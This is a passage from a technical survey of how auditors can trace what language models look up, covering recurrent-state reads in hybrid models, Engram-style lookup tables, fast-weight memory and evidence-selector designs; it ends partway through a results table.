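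### Present but no longer used

The key remains in the vector after the model has turned it into an answer. Kale and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to identify the key from the model's internal vector at a given layer. After the layer where the answer effect rises most, the probes still picked the right key out of three in 62–86% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 33% for guessing. But the moved vector no longer promoted "garden". In three hybrids, including Nemotron-H, the key effect disappeared completely at this layer, their last attention layer. Where more attention followed, the effect fell only partly, by as little as 12% in one profile of Llama-3.1-8B.

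The probe also finds the key early, about ten layers before the key effect peaks in Nemotron-H. If an investigator decodes "Alice" from a layer near the end of the model, the key is present there and the model did use it earlier, but this does not show that the remaining layers are still searching for Alice. Changing the key at that point might do nothing.

A key can also become usable again. In Nemotron 3 Nano, the key effect falls at one attention layer, recovers mainly at a recurrent layer four layers later, and falls again at the last attention layer. After the researchers disrupted the early key, replacing that recurrent layer's output removed 64% of the remaining lookup.

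Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, report a related gap in models that answer two-step questions from trained weights. They found it easier to make a model output an intermediate concept than to make the model use it. They decoded these concepts from recurrent states and other internal vectors, then edited them. The edited models often output the new concept instead of the answer that should follow from it. For example, a model edited to represent Newton might output "Newton" when the correct answer is his first name.

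### A different fact in the recurrent memory

Whether a key is still usable depends on the task. When the facts were about people, objects and places instead of codes and numbers, part of Nemotron-H's key effect remained after the last attention layer. Holding the outputs of the five later recurrent layers at their original values removed this remaining effect. This suggested that those layers were doing their own lookup, which Kale and colleagues tested by changing the contents of the layers' memory.

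The test story is the one about the ball, with Alice in the garden. Two other stories supply replacement memories. They ask about Carol's cup, and they differ from each other only in where Alice and Bob are:

| | Test story | Control memory | Changed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | garden | garden | kitchen |
| Bob | kitchen | kitchen | garden |
| Carol | hall | hall | hall |
| Question | Where is the ball? | Where is the cup? | Where is the cup? |
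| Answer | garden | hall | hall |

The model processes the test story normally. At the story's last token, the researchers replace the states of all the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, using the control memory in one run and the changed memory in another. The question, the other layers and the vector entering these last layers stay the same. In the run with the changed memory, "kitchen" should gain if the layers search their memory for Alice, and "hall" should gain if they only copy the answer from the story that the memory came from.

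| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Odds of kitchen against garden | Odds of kitchen against hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | × 2.7 | × 2.0 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | × 1.7 | × 1.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 4 | × 1.3 | × 1.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |

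Four of the seven hybrids read the changed fact. In Nemotron-H, "kitchen" gained on both rival answers in all 200 stories, and in the other three models it did so in at least 91% of stories. The result held in all four when the researchers wrote the facts as a paragraph.

Two controls support the interpretation that these layers look up Alice. In the first, the changed memory kept Alice's location and swapped two others, and the odds in Nemotron-H moved by a factor of only 1.06. In the second, the researchers moved the facts to different rows, so that Alice's row described someone else. In both models tested, the answer moved toward Alice's new location and not toward the place in her old row.

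The effect rarely changes the model's first choice, because the last attention layer has already put "garden" well ahead. If "garden" is at first 20 times as likely as "kitchen", a factor of 2.7 reduces its lead to about 7 to 1. In Nemotron-H, the changed memory lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The read matters more when that lead is missing. When the researchers repeated the test without the last attention layer's update to the final token, the changed memory made its own place the first choice in 22 percentage points more stories in Nemotron-H. The increase was smaller in the other three models: 1.4 points for Nemotron 3 Nano, 4.4 for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 11 for Granite-4.0-H-Small.

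The later recurrent layers are also not very important in normal use. Replacing their outputs at the last token with averages lowered Nemotron-H's accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 7.6 points when the same was done to five earlier recurrent layers.

### What an attention record would miss

An attention record can't show this read. The researchers changed the memory only in layers after the last attention layer, so every attention weight was identical in the two runs, but the odds of the answer differed by a factor of up to 2.7.

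In ordinary use, both memories come from the same text, and the record would probably list Alice's sentence anyway because an attention layer had also read it. The omission matters more when someone tries to remove evidence. Blocking attention to a sentence does not remove its effect on the recurrent states, so a deletion test that only blocks attention is incomplete in a hybrid. The auditor has to delete the sentence from the prompt and run the model again.

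An auditor can extend the record to a Mamba-2 layer by calculating its read weights. According to the state equation, an earlier token's weight in a recurrent read is the product of its decay factors and the match between its key and the current query, so the auditor needs to save these quantities. Bick and colleagues plot maps of such weights for two models built from Mamba layers. The maps are blurrier than ordinary attention maps, with weight spilling onto neighbouring tokens. Like attention weights, read weights would still need testing.

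### Where the read is missing

It isn't clear why three of the hybrids showed no effect. RecurrentGemma has a simpler state that stores no keys, so a query has nothing to match. But Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 and Nemotron-H-47B have the same type of memory as the models that do read it, and NVIDIA made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which shows the effect, by shrinking the 12B model. An auditor therefore can't tell from a model's design whether it reads its recurrent memory in this way and has to test each model separately.

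The effect also depends on the kind of fact. When room numbers replaced locations, Nemotron-H showed no effect, although it answered those questions more accurately. Granite-4.0-H-Small's factor fell from 1.7 to 1.07. Kale and colleagues suspected that the numbers were harder to read because they took up several tokens, but neither single-token numbers nor numbers written as words restored the effect.

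These findings are compatible with those of Afendulev and colleagues, who found no retrieval from the recurrent state. The read appeared in recurrent layers after the last attention layer, and neither of the models they tested has such layers, because Qwen3.5-4B ends with an attention layer and Falcon-H1-3B has attention in every layer. Afendulev and colleagues also scored only the model's final answer, which a shift in the odds of the size that Kale and colleagues measured would seldom have changed.

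The evidence for the read comes from short, computer-generated lists of facts, which the models continued as plain text rather than as a chat. Nemotron-H answered only about 70% of the questions about these lists correctly, even when choosing among seven candidates. The size of the effect was similar whether its answer was right or wrong. Nobody has run the memory test on natural documents, where a fact may be thousands of tokens back and has had much longer to decay.

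## Explicit lookup tables inside language models: Engram and fast-weight product key memory

Some language models from 2026 contain an explicit table with numbered rows, which separates storage from computation by design. The recurrent state of a hybrid model, by contrast, has no separate slots for its facts.

The main argument for these tables is efficiency. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that predicting text involves both reasoning about new combinations and recalling fixed patterns, such as names and stock phrases. A standard transformer has no lookup operation, so it has to rebuild the fixed patterns every time. They reproduce an example from earlier research, the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the model's internal vector represents a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the next two, and Diana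 only in the sixth. A table could supply the same information in one step.

DeepSeek and Peking University introduced Engram, a lookup table, in January 2026. By September it was part of a released model, and the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives its size in that model as 196 billion parameters. Engram is attractive to auditors because every lookup has an address.

### How Engram looks something up

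At each token, the 27-billion-parameter model in the original paper goes through these steps:

1. It simplifies the tokens by ignoring differences such as capital letters, so "Apple" and "apple" become the same token.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. At the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales", if each word is one token.
3. A *hash function*, a fixed formula that turns any input into a number within a given range, converts each sequence into a row number. There are eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, so the model fetches 16 rows.
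4. It joins the 16 rows into one vector, *e*, and multiplies *e* by two learned matrices to get a key *k* and a value *v*.
5. It computes a gate α, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the value by it.
6. It adds the result to the token's internal vector, and the layer's attention then works on the sum. A small extra component also mixes in gated values from a few earlier tokens, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash omits it.

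The gate is

α = σ(RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d)

where *h* is the token's internal vector, which already contains information from earlier text, and *d* is its length. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and the sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate opens when *h* and the key match and closes when they point in opposite directions. If the match is zero, the gate is 0.5. Unlike read weights, gates don't have to sum to one, so the model can close all of them and take almost nothing from the table.

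### What the addresses show

The first three steps involve no neural network, so anyone with the text and the hash functions can list every row the model will fetch before the model runs. Serving software has to do this if it keeps the table in cheaper memory and fetches rows in advance. Cheng and colleagues stored a table of 100 billion parameters this way, and it slowed the model by less than 3%.

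This list is as exact as a database log, and it needs no threshold. *User as Engram* (2026), which stores facts about individual users in such rows, notes that a row has an effect only at positions where the recent tokens map to it. But attention can then carry that effect to later positions, and the list doesn't show which ones.

Different sequences can also share a row. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 99,092 simplified tokens, which makes almost ten billion possible pairs. Each of its tables has about 16 million rows, so an average row serves about 600 possible pairs in the two-token tables, or 60 million possible triples in the three-token tables. Most of these pairs and triples never occur in real text. Two sequences that share a row in one table will almost never share one in all eight, so the full set of rows still identifies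 the sequence. But each row's content is a compromise between all the sequences that used it in training.

Developers may have little reason to remove this sharing. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) gives the most frequent sequences their own rows, but Chen and colleagues note that this did not improve a model of the same size.

Even when a row isn't shared, it is only a list of numbers learned in training. The log records that the model looked up "Princess of Wales", but not what the row contributed or which documents it came from.

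Engram can look up only tokens already in the text, so its addresses can't contain a computed key, such as "John" in the milk story. If someone asks where the author of *The Pianoplayers* was born, the model can look up the title, but it can't look up "Anthony Burgess" unless it first writes his name. The second step, finding Burgess's birthplace, must happen in the other layers, which keep no such log, or in the model's written reasoning.

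### What the gate adds

A fetched row can have no effect on the model if its gate is closed. Chen and colleagues recorded the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" The gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". This pattern was typical. Among two-token lookups in the first memory layer, rows that were common in ordinary text made up 32% of the lookups but only 3.8% of a measure that combines the gates with the size of the rows. An auditor who gave every fetched row equal weight would overstate the influence of common phrases.

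The gate depends on context, so its value has to be recorded during the run. The row for "a good" had 57 times as much gate energy (the sum of the squared gates) in "the key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". Some of this difference may come from other rows, because the model computes the gate from all the rows at that position together, including those for longer sequences.

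Cheng and colleagues show heatmaps in which gates open at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Their model has eight gates per token, four in each of two layers, and they chose to show the gates that best matched this pattern. They say that not every gate is interpretable. The gates they left out also let information through, so the heatmaps are not a full record of the phrases the model recognised.

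In extreme cases, a model can fetch rows constantly but hardly use them. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models, each with a table of about 1.7 million rows, whose gates nearly closed during training. The average gate value was between 0.0001 and 0.0031, and removing the table barely affected performance. *Think Twice* attributes this to noise from shared rows, among other causes, and notes that earlier layers already combined neighbouring tokens. A log of addresses from these models would look as full as one from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

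### Larger gains in reasoning

Cheng and colleagues compared their model with one of the same total size, trained on the same text, that had more *experts* instead of a lookup table. Experts are blocks of the network that the model activates only for some tokens. The model with the lookup table scored 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 3.4 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but its results table shows 3.0 for MMLU and 3.4 for MMLU-Redux, a revised version.

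Surprisingly, the lookup table helped more with reasoning than with knowledge, though the pattern isn't uniform. The gain was only 0.2 points on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and works, but 4.7 points on C-Eval, a Chinese exam that tests knowledge. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the gain was 0.9 points.

The Engram paper attributes the higher scores to lookup freeing the early layers from rebuilding fixed patterns, which leaves more layers for other work. It supports this with two comparisons between the model with the table and one without it. Predictions made from the early layers' internal vectors were closer to the final answer in the model with the table. The vectors at that model's fifth layer were also most similar to those at about the twelfth layer of the other model. These results fit the explanation, but they don't show that the extra depth caused the higher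 scores.

If the explanation is right, the rows a model looked up while answering a reasoning question may have helped mainly by saving it work. An auditor would then learn little from the list of phrases about how the model reached its conclusion.

### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also directly tested how much the trained model relies on the table by suppressing the table's output. The model kept only 29–44% of its score on factual questions, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text. They warn that the disruption itself may cause errors, especially in tasks that mix several abilities, so they concentrate on these two extremes. The same caution applies to the tests that cut off parts of hybrid models.

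Chen and colleagues did the same with two released models by setting every row of the lookup table to zero. The other model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has a similar lookup table. In the table below, the original model's score without its lookup table is calculated from the 29% of its performance that it kept.

| Model | Questions | Correct with table (%) | Correct without table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engram-27B | TriviaQA | 50.7 | about 15 |
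| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | TriviaQA | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | PopQA | 39.6 | 26.7 |

The answers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash remained well formed but contained the wrong facts, which suggests that the loss was not just general disruption.

These results show where a model stores its facts, not how much the table adds. The comparison model without a table scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, while Engram-27B scores 15% with its table turned off. A model trained with a table learns to rely on it for facts it could have stored elsewhere.

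DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still answers 68% of TriviaQA questions with an empty table, so a large share of its parametric knowledge is in the rest of the network. If the model gives the same answer with the table switched off, an auditor therefore can't conclude that the answer came from the supplied documents.

### Testing individual rows

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, tested how much a model relies on individual rows. They edited 2,000 facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, which adds its rows directly, without Engram's gate. A typical edit might change a person's employer. The edits succeeded on 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of new paraphrases.

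Cai and colleagues then restored the original rows for the fact being tested. Success fell sharply, almost as far as when they undid every edit. Restoring the same number of rows from other edits made no difference. This is strong evidence that the new answers relied on those rows. However, they had written the new facts into these rows themselves, so the test doesn't show that the old facts were stored there.

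Different wordings of a fact also lead to different addresses, so no single row holds it. When the researchers fine-tuned only the rows for the subject's name in the original prompt, 99.0% of the edits worked for that prompt but only 59.1% worked for paraphrases. Their full method covers several wordings, but about 2% of the test paraphrases still led to none of the edited rows, and these caused half of the remaining failures. Facts also share rows, so an edit can affect unrelated questions. Over 92% of the new errors on those questions involved an edited row.

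Questions that require several facts show the limit on computed keys. This method did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model had to answer directly, but it was nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative when the model wrote out its reasoning. Cai and colleagues suggest that the written steps lead to the edited rows, because once the model has written an intermediate name, it can look that name up in the table.

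### Simpler and more flexible addresses

*MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, uses the simplest possible address, the token itself. About two thirds of a typical language model's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately after attention mixes in information from other tokens. MemoryLLM gives these layers only the original token, without context. Each layer's output for a given token is then always the same, so engineers can compute it in advance and store it in a table. Each token has its own unshared row for each layer, and there is no gate.

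This makes the model weaker. A version with 737 million parameters had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for a standard model of the same size.

Jaiswal and colleagues halved the contribution of these layers and found that tasks they classify as recall suffered more than those they classify as reasoning. For example, the LAMBADA score fell by 70% and the Winogrande score by 4%. But the model had scored only 52% on Winogrande before the change, and guessing gives 50%, so the score had little room to fall. LAMBADA, which they count as recall, requires the model to predict a word that depends on a long passage of context. The result is therefore weak evidence that the table holds knowledge and the rest of the model does the reasoning.

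By contrast, *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) lets context influence the address. The token determines the row, but each row has several slots, and the model's internal vector determines which of them the model reads. The word "bank" can then have different slots for money and rivers. An auditor can list the possible slots in advance but has to record which of them the model reads during the run.

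The choices appear to reflect meaning. Li and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that used the same word in either the same sense or different senses. At 117 of the 144 places in the model where such a choice occurs, the read weights differed more, on average, between different senses than between uses of the same sense. The chosen slots showed the same pattern at 110 places. Li and colleagues say that causal experiments are still needed to test whether this behaviour improves the model's answers. *Lngram* (2026) derives the whole address from internal vectors, so it has no advance list.

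### Slots written during reading

The tables described so far hold what a model learned in training. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (January 2026), Zhao and Jones introduced a table that also changes while the model reads. They argue that this makes the model easier to interpret, because explicit writes and reads let them trace retrieved information back to specific input tokens.

Fast-weight product key memory, from Sakana AI, has 262,144 slots. To avoid comparing a query with every key, the model splits the query in half and compares each half with 512 half-keys. Each slot corresponds to a pair of half-keys, and its score is the sum of their two scores. The model picks the eight highest-scoring slots and returns a weighted sum of their values. A gate then controls how much of this sum the model uses.

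The model writes after it has read a chunk of text, normally 512 tokens. It adjusts the slots so that the same query would return something closer to the value of the next token. If only one token in the chunk read a slot, the slot's value changes as follows:

V_new = V_old + g × s × (v_next − v_read)

Here *g* is the gate, *s* is the slot's read weight, v_next is the next token's value and v_read is the read vector. If several tokens read the same slot, the slot changes by the average of their corrections.

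A slot therefore doesn't simply store a token. If eight slots have equal weights and the gate is fully open, each slot and the read vector move by only an eighth of the gap between v_read and v_next. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but it follows from the equations and may help explain why rereading was so useful. In a test that hides numbers in long texts, many of the models found fewer than 10% of the numbers after one reading, more than 50% after two and more than 70% after further readings.

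As with Engram, a model can have the memory without using it. Models with unrestricted attention learned to keep the gates near zero. In a model with only short-range attention, the gates in the lower memory layer were open for nearly every token, while those in the upper layer opened mainly for unfamiliar names.

### A six-digit number

Zhao and Jones illustrate the tracing with a text of about 4,000 tokens, taken from novels, into which they inserted five codes, each paired with a six-digit number. A small model with short-range attention read the text four times. They then asked it for the number paired with code 8320, and it correctly answered 964876.

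For each digit, two memory layers retrieved eight slots each. Zhao and Jones label every slot with the token from its most recent write, and count the slot as a hit if that token is the right next digit from the right place in the text. Only 7 of the 16 slots were hits for the first digit, compared with 13 for the second and at least 10 for each of the others. Zhao and Jones conclude that agreement between slots makes up for individual errors.

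Of the nine misses for the first digit, five came from ordinary prose, such as a phrase about a bottle of water, two came from another code in the same text, and two came from codes 4ad4 and 7ff8, which are not among the five codes in this text. Those last two codes were probably left over from earlier test texts. If so, the memory can mix evidence from different documents, and an auditor who looked only at the current document would not notice.

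It is hard to say which slot the model relied on for the "9". All seven hits contain the same digit from the same place, so, like duplicate sentences in a story, they may matter only as a group. The nine misses did little harm because they pointed to many different words and digits. If they had all contained an "8", the answer might have been different.

The labels also leave out part of what the slots contain. A slot can keep traces of earlier writes, and its latest write may be an average over several tokens. So the blending starts when the model writes to memory, unlike in the early memory networks.

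The model may not have needed its memory for this answer. The inserted number was 89.66% of the way through the text. If that is a position in tokens, the number was only about 420 tokens from the end, within the 512-token range of the model's attention, so the model could have retrieved it through attention directly from the text. The low accuracy after a single reading doesn't rule this out, because only about one inserted number in eight would fall within that range. The large improvement with rereading suggests that the memory matters for most of the questions in the test, but not necessarily for this one. An auditor could check by writing a different number into all the slots that hold 964876, leaving the text unchanged, and seeing which number the model gives.

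## Making the model select its evidence before it answers

The addresses in a lookup table show what a model fetched, but the same network then combines it with everything else it has read. In a stricter design, a *selector* reads the whole text and picks a few sentences, and a separate *answering model* receives only the question and those sentences. This again separates lookup from inference, as the credit program did.

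Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe the general form, which Lei and colleagues proposed for text in 2016:

answer = P(S(x) ⊙ x)

Here x is the text, S is the selector, P is the answering model, and ⊙ blanks out every word the selector did not pick. Someone who disputes the answer can argue either that the selector ignored something important or that the selected words should have led to a different answer. A developer looking for the cause of an error can make the same distinction.

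### What the boundary keeps out

The design guarantees that no unselected sentence reached the answering model as text. But the selector reads everything and may compute the answer before it selects anything, so the design doesn't ensure that the selected words were responsible for the result, although *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) claims that it does.

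Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer's only disappointment is that the film was so short. A selector might treat the word "Iran" as a sign of a negative review and then pass the word "disappointed" to the answering model, which would also conclude that the review is negative. The selected word looks like a sensible reason, although the decision came from a prejudice about Iran.

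The selection can even serve as a code for the answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector and an answering model that learned together to recognise handwritten digits. The selector could reveal only one pixel of each image, but the answering model still named 96% of the digits correctly. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector recognises the digit and reveals a pixel whose position stands for it. A selector for the bAbI stories could similarly use six sentence positions to stand for the six rooms.

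This code works only if the answering model can tell where in the input the selected items came from. *Hide&Seek* (2026) includes a short proof that blanking out the rest of the input reveals their positions. Passing on the sentences without their positions removes the simplest version of the code. Jethani and colleagues also propose evaluating selections with a model trained on random parts of the input, since that training gives it no chance to learn the selector's code.

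To see whether text models might use such codes, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the pattern of selected positions alone. On film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, the classifier was right 69% of the time for the design by Lei and colleagues, which trains the selecting and answering parts together, and 54% of the time for a design that trains them separately. The result shows that the answering models could have used the pattern, but doesn't prove that they did.

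A selector can also leave out the evidence it used to decide what to select. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin suggests heart damage, images of the heart are most informative; otherwise, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can use the troponin result to choose an image, then pass on only that image. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, training the selector and the predictor together favours leaving out the troponin result.

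"John took the milk there" has the same role in the milk story. A selector could use it to identify John as relevant, then pass on only "John moved to the hallway". The answer would be right, but the selected evidence would not show why John's location was relevant. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls this kind of problem *feature leakage*, because the selection carries information about something it leaves out.

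Separating evidence selection from answering doesn't prevent the use of parametric knowledge either. If the capital of Germany is stored in the answering model's weights, the model can give it without using the sentences it receives. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests for this by pairing each question with two contexts, only one of which contains the necessary information. A correct answer with the other context suggests that the answer was already stored in the model's weights.

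Even so, a short selection makes the answering model much easier to test. If the model receives three sentences, an auditor can run it on all eight subsets, including the empty one. This would reveal parametric knowledge and duplicated facts, which an auditor can miss when deleting one sentence at a time. The auditor still wouldn't learn from this test how the selector chose the three sentences.

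### Extracting a chain of sentences

In *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019) built a system of this kind for questions that need several facts. One of their example questions is about the government position held by an actress, who is identified only as the person who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The selector should first find a sentence that links the film to Shirley Temple, and then use her name as the computed key to find one about her career.

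They did not train the selector on labelled supporting facts. Instead, they produced approximate labels automatically:

1. Software finds the names in the text and links any two sentences that share a name or belong to the same paragraph. It ignores very common names.
2. A search finds every path from the question to a sentence that contains the known answer.
3. The system keeps either the shortest path or the one that shares the most wording with the question.
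4. The selector learns to reproduce this path one sentence at a time, taking into account the sentences it has already picked.

The links resemble the shared-word rule that worked badly for hard-read memory networks in 2015, but here the search also uses the known answer. The system needs the links only during training, and the selector works from the raw text when the system answers new questions.

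The BERT-based selector proposes several chains. A second BERT model then receives the question and the selected sentences and marks the answer in them. The table shows results on HotpotQA, with scores out of 100. The second column gives the average number of sentences, and the fourth shows how well the selection matches the supporting facts people labelled.

| Selection | Sentences | Contains the answer (%) | Match with labels (F1) | Answer (F1) |
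|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chain | 2.0 | 76.3 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Five best chains combined | 3.2 | 88.1 | 65.6 | 70.3 |
| Labelled supporting facts | 2.4 | 100 | 100 | 75.4 |

Combining five chains raises the answer score by 4.3 points, although it adds only about one sentence because the chains mostly contain the same sentences. Even when the answering model is given the labelled facts, it falls almost a quarter short of the maximum score, so many errors occur after selection.

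On WikiHop, a set of multiple-choice questions about linked Wikipedia articles, the system answered 76.5% of the test questions correctly. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 71.4%, but it did not use BERT.

Unselected text can still affect a model's answer by changing which sentences are selected. In one comparison, the final answer score was 65.5 when the selector saw each sentence with the rest of its paragraph, and 60.2 when it saw each sentence alone. The answering model received only the selected sentences in both cases.

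Picking sentences in sequence mattered less. Chen and colleagues compared their selector with one that judged every sentence independently. The sequential version scored 1.4 points higher on HotpotQA, 1.7 higher on a harder subset, and 0.3 higher on WikiHop. A selector can therefore find nearly as good a set of sentences without using one to search for the next, so a sequence of selected sentences does not necessarily record a chain of lookups.

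Chen and colleagues also asked crowd workers to answer 50 questions using different sets of evidence. The workers were quite confident in 37 answers based on the extracted chains, 33 based on the labelled facts, and 34 based on the automatically produced shortest paths. Those paths average 1.6 sentences and sometimes skip directly to the answer, so people's confidence is a poor test of whether a selection includes every step.

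### Training a memory network's reads

A weaker remedy leaves the network undivided and trains it to attend to labelled supporting facts. The original memory network learned from such labels and made about half as many errors on bAbI as its successor, which was trained without them. However, Šuster and colleagues cite a later paper that Chen and Durrett withdrew from a 2019 conference. It found that memory networks still did far worse than other models on both WikiHop and bAbI, even with strong supervision of their attention.

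Das, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, returned to the idea with MemReasoner, which adds a memory to a language model. The memory stores a vector for each sentence and information about the order of events. As in the end-to-end memory network, each read vector changes the query for the next read. After the last read, the model finds the sentence vector closest to the read vector and passes only that sentence vector to the component that writes the answer.

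The training can include a penalty for each read that misses the labelled sentence:

v = Softmax(−d₁, −d₂, …, −dₙ)

penalty = −ln v(s)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the read vector and the vector for sentence *i*, and *s* is the labelled sentence. Suppose there are two sentences, at distances 1 and 3. If the label is on the closer one, v(s) is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If it is on the farther one, v(s) is 0.12 and the penalty is 2.13.

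Das and colleagues varied the share of training examples that had such labels. The first two rows of the table show results on two-fact bAbI questions like the one about the milk. The last two show the same models' results on questions that need only one fact.

| Accuracy (%) | No labels | 1% labelled | 100% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fact questions | 38 | 76 | nearly 100 |
| Two-fact questions with unfamiliar places | 20.7 | 49.6 | 63.9 |
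| One-fact questions | 45 | 52 | 56 |
| One-fact questions in 4,000 tokens of text | 14 | 53 | 38 |

On another two-step task, which involves tracing the values of variables, labelling only 1% of the examples raised accuracy from 28.1% to more than 90%. But 28.1% is a low starting point, and the labels may partly make up for a model that is hard to train. The three-hop network from 2015 answered 86% of the two-fact bAbI questions correctly without any labels.

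The test with unfamiliar places is the most useful for an auditor. It replaces the places in the stories with ones that never appeared in training, such as a library instead of an office, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model relied on the story. The fully labelled model got over a third of these questions wrong, despite its nearly perfect score on familiar places.

The results on one-fact questions suggest that the model did not learn a general way to look things up. Even with every training example labelled, it answered only 56% of these easier questions correctly. In longer texts, the model trained with 1% of the labels did better than the one trained with all of them. This may be because the labels taught the model to make two particular reads, even when the question didn't need both.

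Two other models in the study, a recurrent transformer and a Mamba model, gained much less from supporting-fact labels. However, they learned from the labels differently, by writing out the supporting facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MemReasoner's design.

### Multi-step questions with one-step solutions

Training a model on labelled facts and scoring its selections against them both rest on the assumption that the model has to connect the facts to find them. Chen and Durrett (2019) tested this assumption in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, using models that score each sentence separately and so can't use what they learn from one sentence to look for another. The table shows how often these models picked a sentence containing the answer.

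| Accuracy (%) | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD, mostly one-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 66.1 | 57.2 | 88.0 |
| Simple model | 60.9 | 45.4 | 70.0 |
| Random sentence | 6.5 | 5.4 | 22.1 |

One HotpotQA question asks where the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The model is meant to use one sentence to get from the family to the Oberoi Group, and a second to find that the group's head office is in Delhi. But both sentences share words with the question, and the second shares "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office". A selector could therefore pick both sentences labeled as evidence without connecting them.

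These figures somewhat overstate what one-step methods can do, since a sentence may contain several plausible answers. Chen and Durrett acknowledge this but say such cases are a minority.

Models can also answer many multiple-choice questions without reading the documents. If a question asks for someone's employer, for example, only one option might be an organisation. On WikiHop, a model that saw only the question and the options got 59.7% right, compared with 56.0–64.8% for three published systems that read the documents. On a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA, a memory network scored 68.8%, less than one point more than a model that saw no documents. When models had to mark the answer in the text, the memory network had an F1 of 26.1, compared with 56.5 for a stronger reading model.

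In *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) asked whether models benefit from having the full chain. They trained and tested models on HotpotQA questions with two supporting passages, providing either both passages in order or only the one that contained the answer. Adding the other passage raised BERT's F1 from 77.86 to 79.15 and an older model's from 70.00 to 70.75. A selector that supplied both passages would have logged two pieces of evidence, although one was usually enough.

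The missing passage did contain useful information. When Wang and colleagues added a component that explicitly compares the answer passage with both the question and the first passage, the older model's F1 rose to 74.26. When they replaced the first passage with a second copy of the answer passage, F1 fell back to 70.23, so the improvement came from the first passage and not from making the model larger.

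The experiment probably understates the value of the first passage in ordinary use. Models that receive only the answer passage don't have to find it, but in ordinary use they may need the first passage to do so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up requires knowing the answer in advance. They also cite a study by Min and colleagues in which people could answer 80% of HotpotQA questions without the full chain, often because the text mentioned only one thing of the right type, such as a single sports team.

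### The cost in accuracy

In recent systems, selecting evidence well often improves accuracy. *SciEGQA* (2025) tested models on questions about scientific papers, giving them the whole paper, the relevant pages, or only the relevant parts of those pages. Accuracy rose each time the input was narrowed, but remained below 100%. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) breaks questions into smaller ones and keeps only the passages it identifies as relevant. Removing this selection lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points on three sets of multi-step questions.

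A selection can also be too narrow. *AuthTrace* (2026) compared the smallest labelled set of evidence with a larger, noisier set from a retrieval system. The extra text sometimes helped the model interpret quotations or work out what a phrase referred to.

Selectors that judge passages one at a time also miss evidence that matters only in combination. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) used a model that judges whether a text supports a given statement. On HotpotQA, the model's AUROC was 0.664 when it judged single passages and 0.881 when it judged pairs, distinguishing the two necessary passages from other pairs. The AUROC of another signal, based on the similarity between the question and a passage, fell from 0.819 on two-step questions to 0.677 on four-step ones.

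In *SupportChain*, Gu (2026) measured the effect of a strict boundary in a system built on Qwen3.5-9B. The system splits a question into smaller questions and retrieves passages for each. For each smaller question, the model copies one sentence from a passage and gives a short answer. The model then writes the final answer from five passages and notes that contain the smaller questions and their answers, but not the copied sentences.

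| Final model receives | MuSiQue (F1) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
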